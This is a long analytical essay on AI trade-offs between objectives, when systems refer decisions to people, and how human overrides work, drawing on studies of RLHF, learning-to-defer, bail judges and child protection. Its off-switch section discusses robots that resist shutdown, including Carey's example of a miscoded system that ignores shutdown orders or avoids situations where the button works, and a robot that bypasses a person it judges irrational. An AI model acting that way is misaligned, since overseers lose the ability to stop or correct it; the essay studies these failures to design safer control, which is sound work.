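This disagreement matters less to a system's designer than one might expect. The system needs to represent the correct weight as unknown if epistemicism is right, and as nonexistent if Wang is right. Either way, a report that names a single winner leaves out something the person affected would want to know. The two views differ on what to do next, since more research into people's preferences could eventually resolve ignorance but not real incomparability.

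Another objection is that the conclusion applies only to systems with a single set of weights. Wang more or less grants this and sketches a detector that compares several sets. The argument about trust also seems weak. A satnav's inability to identify hard choices between routes doesn't make people distrust it, and Wang concedes that people have long accepted ordinary software with the same limitation.

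Recognising a hard choice wouldn't settle who should make it. Wang thinks that people resolve such choices by deliberating and changing their priorities, and that no current AI agent can change its own objectives this way. Even if one could, people might want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. Wang is happy for a holiday to be picked arbitrarily. An arbitrary pick between B and C is also fine, as long as the passenger can switch.

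### Whether one number is enough

Researchers who build learning systems have a related dispute. In *reinforcement learning*, software tries out actions and learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that maximising a single reward number is enough to account for intelligence in general, and said that this number could represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an intelligent system needs a separate reward for each objective.

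They argue partly from the dent in the front, which can make software that maximises a weighted sum miss what its owner wants. They add that no single number can represent strict priority. Suppose that comfort comes first and that risk and time can each take any value on a continuous scale. Every level of risk would need its own stretch of the number line, with room for every journey time, and no two stretches could overlap. This is impossible because there are more levels of risk than there are separate stretches on a line.

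These points are correct but prove less than they seem to. With only five styles to choose from, a weight above about 0.67 gives the same answer as putting comfort first. A single number can also select E if it isn't a plain weighted sum. For example, the designers could score each style by its journey time, adding 1,000 minutes if it makes more than 25% of passengers sick. That works for choosing from a finished list, but it is harder for software that learns from one trip at a time, because a sickness rate can only be measured over many trips.

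Silver and his co-authors also regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the single reward is the special case, since it covers only problems with one objective. They also argue from biology that pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they doubt that one signal could handle both. This argument is less convincing, since a single signal could take account of how long the animal has gone without food.

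For anyone who wants to let people override a system, their best argument is that people change their minds about what matters. Software that has learned about time and sickness separately can adapt almost at once when a passenger decides that comfort matters more, but if it has only received the total, it can't tell which part came from sickness and may have to learn again from the beginning. This is a good reason to keep the objectives separate, whatever one thinks about intelligence in general.

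### How language models get their trade-offs

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, also has to balance objectives, but nobody assigns each objective a numerical weight. Its developers commonly show people, called *annotators*, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The trade-offs are implicit in the annotators' many small choices.

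Suppose a user writes that she feels tired and can't concentrate. Annotators may prefer different answers depending on whether they put accuracy first, want users to see a doctor or want to calm them down. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) calls the freedom to choose among these answers *discretion*, by analogy with judges who have to apply conflicting principles.

They measured it on two public collections of such comparisons, one from the AI company Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and avoiding racism and sexism, and had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

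When the principles conflicted, annotators of the Anthropic data tended to put rejecting cruelty and conspiracy theories ahead of being helpful or protecting free speech, but they didn't follow any principle every time. In other pairs, at least one principle favored one answer and none favored the other. Annotators of the Anthropic data still chose the answer no principle favored in 28.9% of these pairs, compared with 14.4% in the other collection. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which seems harsh. By their definition, one principle can settle a pair if the other 20 are neutral, and an annotator may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs.

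They also found, more troublingly, that training two language models did not bring the models' priorities closer to the annotators'. For each annotator or model, the researchers ranked the principles by how often each one won, then counted how many pairs of principles two rankings put in opposite orders. Two random rankings would differ on about half. On the Anthropic data, reward models trained on the annotators' choices differed from the annotators on 14% and 21% of pairs. But when the researchers used such reward models to train the language models, disagreement with the annotators rose from 69% to 71% for Llama-3 8B and from 39% to 44% for Mistral-7B. These are small models by current standards, and newer training methods may do better. Still, a developer can't assume that a language model ranks principles as its annotators do just because the reward model does.

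Developers also write principles down. According to Anthropic's description of its list as of January 2025, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model drew one principle at a time when it criticised its own answers in training. It would see each principle many times, but this does not determine which should take priority when two conflict.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) names three goals that it acknowledges can conflict: empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company's licence to operate. It handles these conflicts through a *chain of command*, in which OpenAI's instructions come before those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's come before the user's. This is a form of strict priority, but it ranks the parties giving instructions instead of the objectives. Most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users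 can override within fixed boundaries.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. So OpenAI keeps the authority to balance the broad goals, and the model is supposed to follow the resulting rules. This lets everyone find out who decided, but people who are neither developers nor users, such as someone a chatbot defames, have no place in the chain and depend on OpenAI to consider them.

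Publishing a rule also doesn't prove that a model follows it. The *Model Spec* notes that OpenAI's production models don't yet fully reflect it. Anyone judging such a model therefore has to test it on cases where the principles conflict and record which one it follows.

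## Choosing which decisions go to a person

Any rule for settling trade-offs will handle some cases badly, and a person should review those. People can't review every case, so the system needs a way to pick out the ones they should. It can refer a case to a person when the answer depends on how someone weights the objectives, or when its facts are likely to be wrong. These two kinds of case call for different questions, and often for different people to answer them.

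### Asking when acceptable weights disagree

Wang sketches a way for software to detect hard choices, or choices between *incommensurable* options. The method builds on a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury, but a single person can have all of these rankings in mind.

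In machine learning, an *ensemble* is a group of models that vote on an answer. A majority or a weighted vote is normally enough, but Wang requires unanimity. As an algorithm, the proposal goes like this:

1. List the weights that would be acceptable.
2. Score every option under each weight and note which one wins.
3. If the same option wins under every weight, choose it.
4. If the options tie under every weight, pick any of them.
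5. If different options win under different weights, treat the choice as hard and ask a person.

In the ride example, where the lowest weighted sum wins, suppose the designers accept any *w* from 0.3 to 0.6 minutes per percentage point of sickness risk. Style B (23 minutes, 18% sick) wins throughout that range, so the car uses B without asking. If the designers instead accept 0.5 to 0.8, the winner depends on the weight. At 0.5, B wins with a sum of 32, against 33 for C (27 minutes, 12% sick). At 0.8, C wins with 36.6, against 37.4 for B. The car therefore asks the passenger.

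The disagreement also passes the small-improvement test. If the engineers make C six seconds faster, its total falls by 0.1, but B still wins at a weight of 0.5 and C at 0.8. C would have to be more than a minute faster to win at every weight in the range.

The software can find this out by checking only the lowest and highest weights in the range. The gap between two styles' totals changes at a constant rate as *w* rises, so a style that wins at both ends also wins everywhere in between.

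Wang calls this approach a conceptual exploration, doesn't test whether it is feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score. Someone also has to choose the range of weights. Reasonable designers could defend either 0.3 to 0.6 or 0.5 to 0.8, but the car would never refer this choice to a person under the first range and always would under the second. A range from 0.2 to 0.8 would add style A as a third candidate. Whoever sets the range therefore also decides how much work people will have, and a company can narrow it to save on staff.

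The ensemble can also be wrong when all its weights select the same style. The passenger whose train leaves in 22 minutes needs style E, but no weighted sum selects E. Every weight from 0.3 to 0.6 selects B, so the car drives in style B without asking and she misses her train. The ensemble can only detect doubt about the weights it has, not a missing objective or a deadline missing from its inputs.

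An alternative would be to train a language model on people's reports of which choices they find hard. Wang thinks this is possible in theory but not in practice, because people would have to distinguish incommensurable options from ones they are indifferent between or know too little about, and few people have had a reason to learn the difference.

### Uncertain facts and disputed weights

Machine-learning researchers have done much more work on the other reason for asking a person. In *learning to defer*, software learns both to make predictions and to choose which cases to pass to a human expert. It compares its likely error rate with the expert's, adding a penalty to the expert's side for the time the expert would spend.

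*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes an experiment with a penalty of 1 for an expert's wrong answer and 0.05 for consulting the expert, before rescaling. If software is 90% sure of its answer, its expected penalty for answering is 0.10. Deferring to an expert who is right 97% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, so the software should defer. If the expert is right only 93% of the time, the expected penalty for deferring rises to 0.12, and the software should answer by itself.

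In that experiment, the software sorted small photographs with added random noise into ten categories and could consult three simulated experts. The researchers created each expert by adding errors to labels from real people, so that it was knowledgeable about only four categories. The method learned to send photographs to the more suitable experts, and the experts it consulted were right substantially more often than those the comparison methods consulted. This is encouraging for a hospital or insurer whose staff have different specialities, although simulated experts don't get tired or learn to trust the software too much. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies experts whose ability changes over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with too many cases to handle.

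All of this requires a right answer. The researchers can count the experts' errors because a photograph either shows a horse or doesn't, but nobody can label B or C as the correct driving style in the same way. Software trained to defer on trade-offs would learn which staff agree with whoever labelled the training cases, and could easily treat that agreement as expertise.

Both kinds of doubt can arise in the ride example. Suppose the designers have settled on *w* = 0.5 but don't know whether workers have resurfaced a road on today's route. If they have, C makes 8% of passengers sick instead of 12%, its total drops from 33 to 31, and it beats B. The car should ask about the road, and someone at the highways department is more likely to know than the passenger. But if the designers know the figures and accept any weight from 0.5 to 0.8, no fact about the road will help, so the car should ask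 the passenger whether she would spend four more minutes to lower her risk of sickness from 18% to 12%.

A reviewer who sees only "low confidence, please review" can't tell whether the system needs more information or a decision about how to weigh the objectives. The system can't work this out from how evenly its probabilities are spread, because, as Wang points out, a 50/50 split may come from ignorance, equality or incommensurability. Designers can distinguish ignorance from incommensurability by running the calculation twice, first varying the forecasts within their margins of error while holding the weights fixed, then varying the weights while holding the forecasts fixed. If only varying the forecasts changes the winning option, the system needs more information. If only varying the weights changes it, someone with the authority to decide must do so. If both change it, the factual question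 should come first, since the answer may remove the conflict.

In an intermediate case, a passenger has a firm view of how much time her comfort is worth, and the car has no record of it. The car still has to ask, but because she already holds this preference, it can store her answer and won't need to ask again on a similar trip. If she finds the choice hard and picks C only because she has to pick something, storing her answer would turn an arbitrary choice into a permanent setting. So the car should ask whether she wants to use C in future.

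### When waiting for permission pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that is trying to serve a person would gain by letting her stop it. In the model, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to her. It can act without letting her intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off has a value of 0.

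Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts, the average result is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. If it waits and the person never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, for an average of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Waiting therefore gains 2, the average loss she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a person who never makes a mistake, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

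People make mistakes, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a calculation that works for any error rate. If the person errs at rate *q* whether the action is good or bad, she allows a good one with probability 1 − *q* and a bad one with probability *q*. The average is 2.4(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 2.4 − 4.4*q*. This is more than 0.4, the average from acting without asking, only while *q* is below about 0.45, so in this example even a fairly unreliable person is worth asking.

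The two kinds of error needn't be equally common, though. A reviewer who approves everything allows every bad action, so waiting for her yields 0.4, the same as not asking. Waiting for one who refuses everything yields 0. An organisation that reports only how often its reviewers agree with the system can't tell a reviewer who approves everything from a very good one.

The original paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Its formula puts the probability that the person allows an action of value *U* at 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 2, the person wrongly stops the +4 action about 12% of the time and wrongly allows the −5 action about 8% of the time. Waiting then yields about 1.96. The assumption seems reasonable for an attentive adult, but not for someone who doesn't understand what is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues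 give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Whether a robot has reason to wait for a person also depends on its own uncertainty. If it were certain that the action was worth +4, waiting would yield 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 4 if the person ever errs. So an overconfident system has no reason to wait for a fallible person. Designers can't fix this by making the system very uncertain about everything, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the uncertainty lowered the value the robot produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

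Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested this with software that learned a simulated person's preferences from 30 error-prone comparisons. In 1,000 simulations, the version that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never deferred to her. Three versions that also tracked the uncertainty in that estimate sometimes deferred, and their decisions differed little from one another, so even a rough measure of uncertainty is much more useful to a designer than none.

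### What the game leaves out

In the game, the reason to ask a person is that her answer provides information. This reasoning suits a passenger with a firm preference that the car doesn't know, but it suits a hard choice less well, because she has no preference yet for her answer to reveal. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who can't tell two options apart and would accept either. They attach a small penalty to her indecision and find that a robot that already knows her preferences then does better not to ask.

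Benavoli and colleagues also extend the game to a person with several competing objectives and get much the same results. But these results apply only when one action is better than another on every objective. They don't cover real trade-offs, where the robot is undecided. Benavoli and colleagues expect the robot to defer more often when it has several objectives to estimate, because it will be less certain about them. That is plausible, but the better reason to ask about a hard choice is that the decision belongs to the passenger, whether or not the car learns anything from her answer.

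Another objection is that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns what a person wants from what she does. It is the general theory behind the off-switch game.) One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and believes that the −50 outcome is worth +54. It is suitably uncertain about which outcome it will get, but not about the sign. When the person orders it to shut down, it sees only a reason to continue. This happens in 5% of cases, and the average loss across all cases is 2.5, which is more than the person can ever gain from the game.

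If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown order, the person can earn 0.9 on average by asking for the safe action and shutting the system down if it does something else. But Carey shows that this fails if the faulty system can avoid situations where the shutdown button works.

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave reply that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. This is true but doesn't help much, since people install an off switch for when something else has gone wrong. Carey more usefully suggests a small, separately verified module that carries out shutdown orders whatever the rest of the system computes. The system would also need some incentive to keep the module and none to disable it. Carey thinks such a system is quite feasible within the same theory, but doesn't build one.

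Wängberg and colleagues object that the original game assumes a bell-shaped belief about the action's value and a particular pattern of human error. Their version allows any belief and any pattern of error by treating a mistaken person as someone who rationally pursues the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli and colleagues call this counterintuitive and add that the robot in such a model never learns what she prefers. The first criticism is fair as a point about psychology, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because anyone who makes a mistake when there are only two options picks the worse one. The second is more serious, because a robot that learned from her answers would have another reason to ask.

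Wängberg and colleagues also show that a robot in the game won't let the person decide if it considers her too irrational to know what is good for her, even if its only goal is to benefit her. Its estimate of *q* may be wrong, and she would have no way to correct it. This looks unavoidable in the game because the robot can act without asking only by bypassing her control. But designers of real systems can use the calculation to decide when the system should ask for permission, and keep the off switch working whatever the result.

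The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only her assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

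| Her computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The overall average is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, because she then knows that any code it asks about is new. So an assistant that serves a perfectly rational person may do best by sometimes not asking, even though it occasionally runs code she would have been right to refuse.

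Giving the person more information can mean that the assistant should ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if she can see only the first digit of the version number, but less often if she can see the whole number. Garber and colleagues find that a limited ability to exchange messages can have the same effect.

The paper offers a solution to this problem. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. In the file example, the assistant would add "this is new code" or "this is old code" to its request. The person would then agree only in the +3 and +5 cases, and the average would be 2, better than either of the earlier policies. A request for permission should therefore include what the system knows that the person doesn't. This is easy when the only fact to pass on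 is whether the code is new or old, but harder when a model has used hundreds of facts about a customer.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a different approach, giving the system five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having little impact on its surroundings, and doing its task. The paper proves that this ensures deference in a single round of the game with private information. For several rounds, it gives a limit on how often the system breaks a safety property, even if the system has learned its objectives slightly wrongly.

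This avoids making deference depend on a calculation about the task, but it can worsen the result. If the assistant in the file example always had to ask and couldn't say what it had found, it would achieve 1 instead of 7/4. An allowance for small errors also doesn't cover Carey's sign error, which is large.

### Time, workload and unanswered requests

The off-switch game includes no penalty for asking. If each question lowers the payoff by *c*, waiting in the earlier example is worthwhile only when *c* is below 2 − 4.4*q*, where *q* is the person's error rate. This limit is 1.56 for a person who errs 10% of the time and 0.24 for one who errs 40% of the time, so even a brief interruption might outweigh the benefit of asking the second person.

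Some decisions, such as the millisecond stock trades that Wängberg and colleagues mention, are made too quickly to go to a person. Wang concedes that a car can't safely hand over every hard choice, and thinks the same is probably true of automated trading, healthcare and military uses. This greatly limits what the ensemble can do, since Wang recommends paying most attention to hard choices in systems that decide slowly or rarely.

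There may be too many slow decisions for people to review. Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 applications a week, the acceptable weights lead to different decisions on 15% of them, and an underwriter needs 20 minutes to review each of those. That makes 300 requests and 100 hours of work a week. Three underwriters with 30 hours each can handle 270 requests, so the backlog grows by 30 a week, and after ten weeks a new request has to wait more than a week. If the underwriters hurry, their error rate may rise. With the numbers from the game, an increase from 5% to 25% would reduce the value of asking from 2.18 to 1.3, before counting anyone's time.

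It is better to rank requests by how much is at stake than to reduce their number by narrowing the range of weights, which would exclude some reasonable views. In the ride example, with weights from 0.5 to 0.8, choosing B is worse than choosing C by at most the equivalent of 0.8 minutes, and choosing C is worse than choosing B by at most one minute. The choice may be hard, but the difference is too small to justify waking a sleeping passenger. An application for which the same calculation gives a difference of several thousand pounds should go to an underwriter first.

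This calculation comes from *robust optimisation*, a family of methods for choosing well when some numbers are unknown. Wang thinks such methods can be adapted for hard choices but warns that they assume a correct weight exists. Here they only determine which requests come first, so the assumption does little harm.

Wang discusses choosing arbitrarily when nobody answers a request. This is fast and takes few resources, but it isn't suitable for grave choices and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for the result. The obvious alternative is to stop, which carries no penalty in the off-switch game. If the person makes no mistakes and the robot stays off when she doesn't reply, waiting for her is better than acting as long as she answers more than one request in six.

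Stopping usually does some harm. A car that stops in a motorway lane is in danger, and a patient whose treatment is on hold may get worse. Suppose that stopping is worth −3 instead of 0, whether the person orders it or the system does it because she hasn't replied. If she always answers and never makes a mistake, the average is now 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If she answers with probability *r*, the average is 1.2*r* − 3(1 − *r*). Asking her is then better than acting without asking her only if *r* is above about 0.81. The designers therefore need to know how much harm stopping would do and how often people answer in time. They have to measure the response rate with the staff and workload that the system will really have.

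## Designing the override and testing it

An operator who receives a case needs a way to change its outcome. An override can take at least six forms, which differ in what she has to know, how long they take and whether she can reverse them.

| Form | What the operator needs to know | Time | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | That continuing would be worse than stopping here | Seconds | The system can restart, but the lost time is gone |
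| Delay | How long the decision can wait, and what she could find out meanwhile | Seconds to order, then hours or days | Yes, unless a deadline passes |
| Choose another option | The other options and what each sacrifices | Seconds to minutes | Until somebody acts on the choice |
| Change the weight | How the new weight would affect many cases | Seconds for one passenger, weeks for a company's rule | For future decisions only |
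| Replace the decision | The facts of the case, well enough to decide without the system | Seconds at the wheel, perhaps days for an underwriter | Depends on the decision |
| Suspend the system | Whether a fault affects many cases, and who or what will decide instead | Minutes to order, perhaps weeks to end | Yes, but a backlog builds up |

Stopping and delaying are the overrides that require the least knowledge. A passenger who feels ill can ask the car to pull over without knowing anything about driving styles. An underwriter can hold a renewal for a week because a blood test looks odd, before forming an opinion on the premium. Designers easily forget to include a delay option, and an operator who has only "accept" and "reject" buttons has to guess even if she would rather investigate first.

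Choosing another option means picking one that the system has already evaluated, such as style E for the passenger whose train leaves in 22 minutes. Replacing the decision means making one the system never considered, such as a premium the underwriter works out herself. Replacement gives her more freedom, but her mistakes are harder to spot because nobody has estimated how the new premium performs on each objective.

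Changing a weight also affects later decisions. That is fine for a passenger's own comfort setting, but an underwriter who changed a weight to help one customer would change the premiums of thousands of others. She should make a one-off exception instead. If the same exception recurs, whoever has authority over the rule should reconsider the weight. Suspending the system makes sense when a fault affects many cases, but only if the organisation has another way to decide. Staff who haven't priced a policy by hand for five years may not be able to resume at short notice.

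An override can also be partial. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who could adjust an algorithm's forecast. In its review of earlier research, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that people will knowingly give up some accuracy for some control over the output, and that having some control makes them less likely to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. An insurer that let underwriters adjust each price by up to 5% might therefore get them to use the model more, but that wouldn't show that their adjustments were good.

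### What makes an override real

Even with a prominent override button, an operator can effectively override a system only if she has the information to see that something is wrong, the time to look into it, the competence to judge it and the authority to act. She also needs to know that nobody will punish her for using the override.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case in which operators seem to have had most of them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that shows them a risk score from 1 to 20 and labels some cases as mandatory, so staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores and checked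 whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It leads to *commission errors*, in which an operator acts on bad advice, and *omission errors*, in which she fails to act because the system didn't raise an alarm. The Allegheny staff appear to have avoided many errors of both kinds. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory but only 57% of those in which the label was a mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the score was too low and about 30% otherwise.

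The staff could do this partly because they still had the phone call and the county's records, which contained the correct family history even when the tool had misread it. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether newer staff would do as well. The corrected score used for comparison can also be wrong about a child, but later visits support the staff's judgement. Among investigated cases in the 11-to-15 band, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

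An explanation of the system's output can't necessarily replace this kind of independent evidence. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an initial answer and could change it after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers had tampered with the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. Participants abandoned an average of about one correct answer for a wrong recommendation and corrected 0.6 wrong ones, so consulting the AI made them slightly less accurate.

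The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency was associated with more wrongful deference, in which people abandoned correct answers to follow the AI. The net association in the study's statistical model was +0.173. Perceived transparency was directly associated with less wrongful deference (−0.255), but people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and the indirect association through those two beliefs was larger (+0.428).

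However, the experiment randomised only the explanation. Participants rated the AI after finishing the task, so those who deferred to it may have justified deferring by rating it competent. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning correct answers was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Matschak and colleagues suggest that people should record their own judgement before seeing an explanation and justify any later change. Justifying the change seems more promising, since participants had already given an initial answer and still deferred.

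Complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on a system, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Some jobs leave very little time for a decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually took less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions.

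The penalty for overriding an algorithm can be unofficial. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation is blamed less if the defendant commits a crime. By that reasoning, she risks more blame if she is lenient when the algorithm advises against it.

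Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants missed court or committed new offences. An organisation that wants honest overrides should therefore judge staff on how they reached their decisions, because anyone who makes enough decisions will have some that end badly.

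Ben Green criticizes policies that require human oversight for assuming that people can do the checking expected of them. When people can't, he argues, the requirement makes a faulty system look safer than it is. Whether he is right depends on how well people override AI decisions in practice.

### Do overrides improve decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these experiments mostly tested whether people know when to override the AI.

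The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. One set of experiments used AIs that were each 73% accurate on different tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a problem for the many organisations that buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it.

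The pattern holds for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people using AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' errors, but the agreement with the earlier analysis is reassuring because the two share almost no studies.

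In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. It also linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Both 2026 findings are exploratory, and the experiments that used explanations or divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

An average also hides differences between operators. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, rejecting 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

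A judge may override the algorithm because she is willing to take more risk than its designers, which isn't a mistake in prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 (20%) miss court or get arrested again. If the rate would have been 17% for the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, she has chosen worse than the algorithm, and a preference for releasing more people can't explain the difference.

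Some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release are in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers could extrapolate from those judges' results to estimate the missing outcomes.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges and in similar cases, but made better use of facts it didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic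 factors such as race. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would reduce misconduct on average but lose what the best judges add.

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from a randomised trial in child protection, with a sample of 4,681 (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child going into foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, and consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose scores were available than in the control group, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall.

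The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they didn't achieve this by following the score. Grimon and Mills think workers were considering how much an investigation would help, which is different from how much danger a child is in. A high-risk family that social workers already know well may gain little from another visit. The workers also considered fairness and what the law would allow them to do next.

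The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't, so it shows that the score helped the workers. The evidence that the workers improved on the score is weaker, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how such a group would have done, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better on both children's safety and fairness.

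Operators can also override a fair system in unfair ways. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

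Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They didn't follow either closely, though most would have earned more if they had. Those working alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, and the discriminatory AI turned the preference for women into a preference for men. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices equally in all three groups. So human oversight failed to correct the discriminatory system, and people could still act on their own prejudices with the fair one.

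### When the measure omits an objective

In a hypothetical example, a system chooses between two options in each of 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Operators override 120 of its decisions, correcting 50 errors but reversing 70 correct decisions, so the number of errors rises to 120.

These operators are about four times as good as chance at finding the system's errors, but they still do harm because the system makes so few. If they had picked 120 cases at random, they would have corrected about 12 errors and spoiled about 108 good decisions, for a total of 196 errors. With two options, overriding reduces errors only if the operators are right more than half the time when they do it, and these operators are right 42% of the time.

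Suppose that 30 of the 70 spoiled decisions served a legitimate objective that the measure omitted. For example, the measure may have counted only how well premiums matched expected claims, while the insurer's rules let underwriters make allowances for hardship. Those 30 overrides weren't errors, so the error count falls to 90, and the operators appear to have improved on the system's 100.

Their improvement is larger than that. If they were right to change those 30 decisions, the system was wrong about them, so by the fuller measure it made 130 errors on its own and the operators reduced them to 90. Some of the 50 corrections may have harmed the omitted objective, though, so somebody would have to check those too, along with the 880 decisions the operators left alone.

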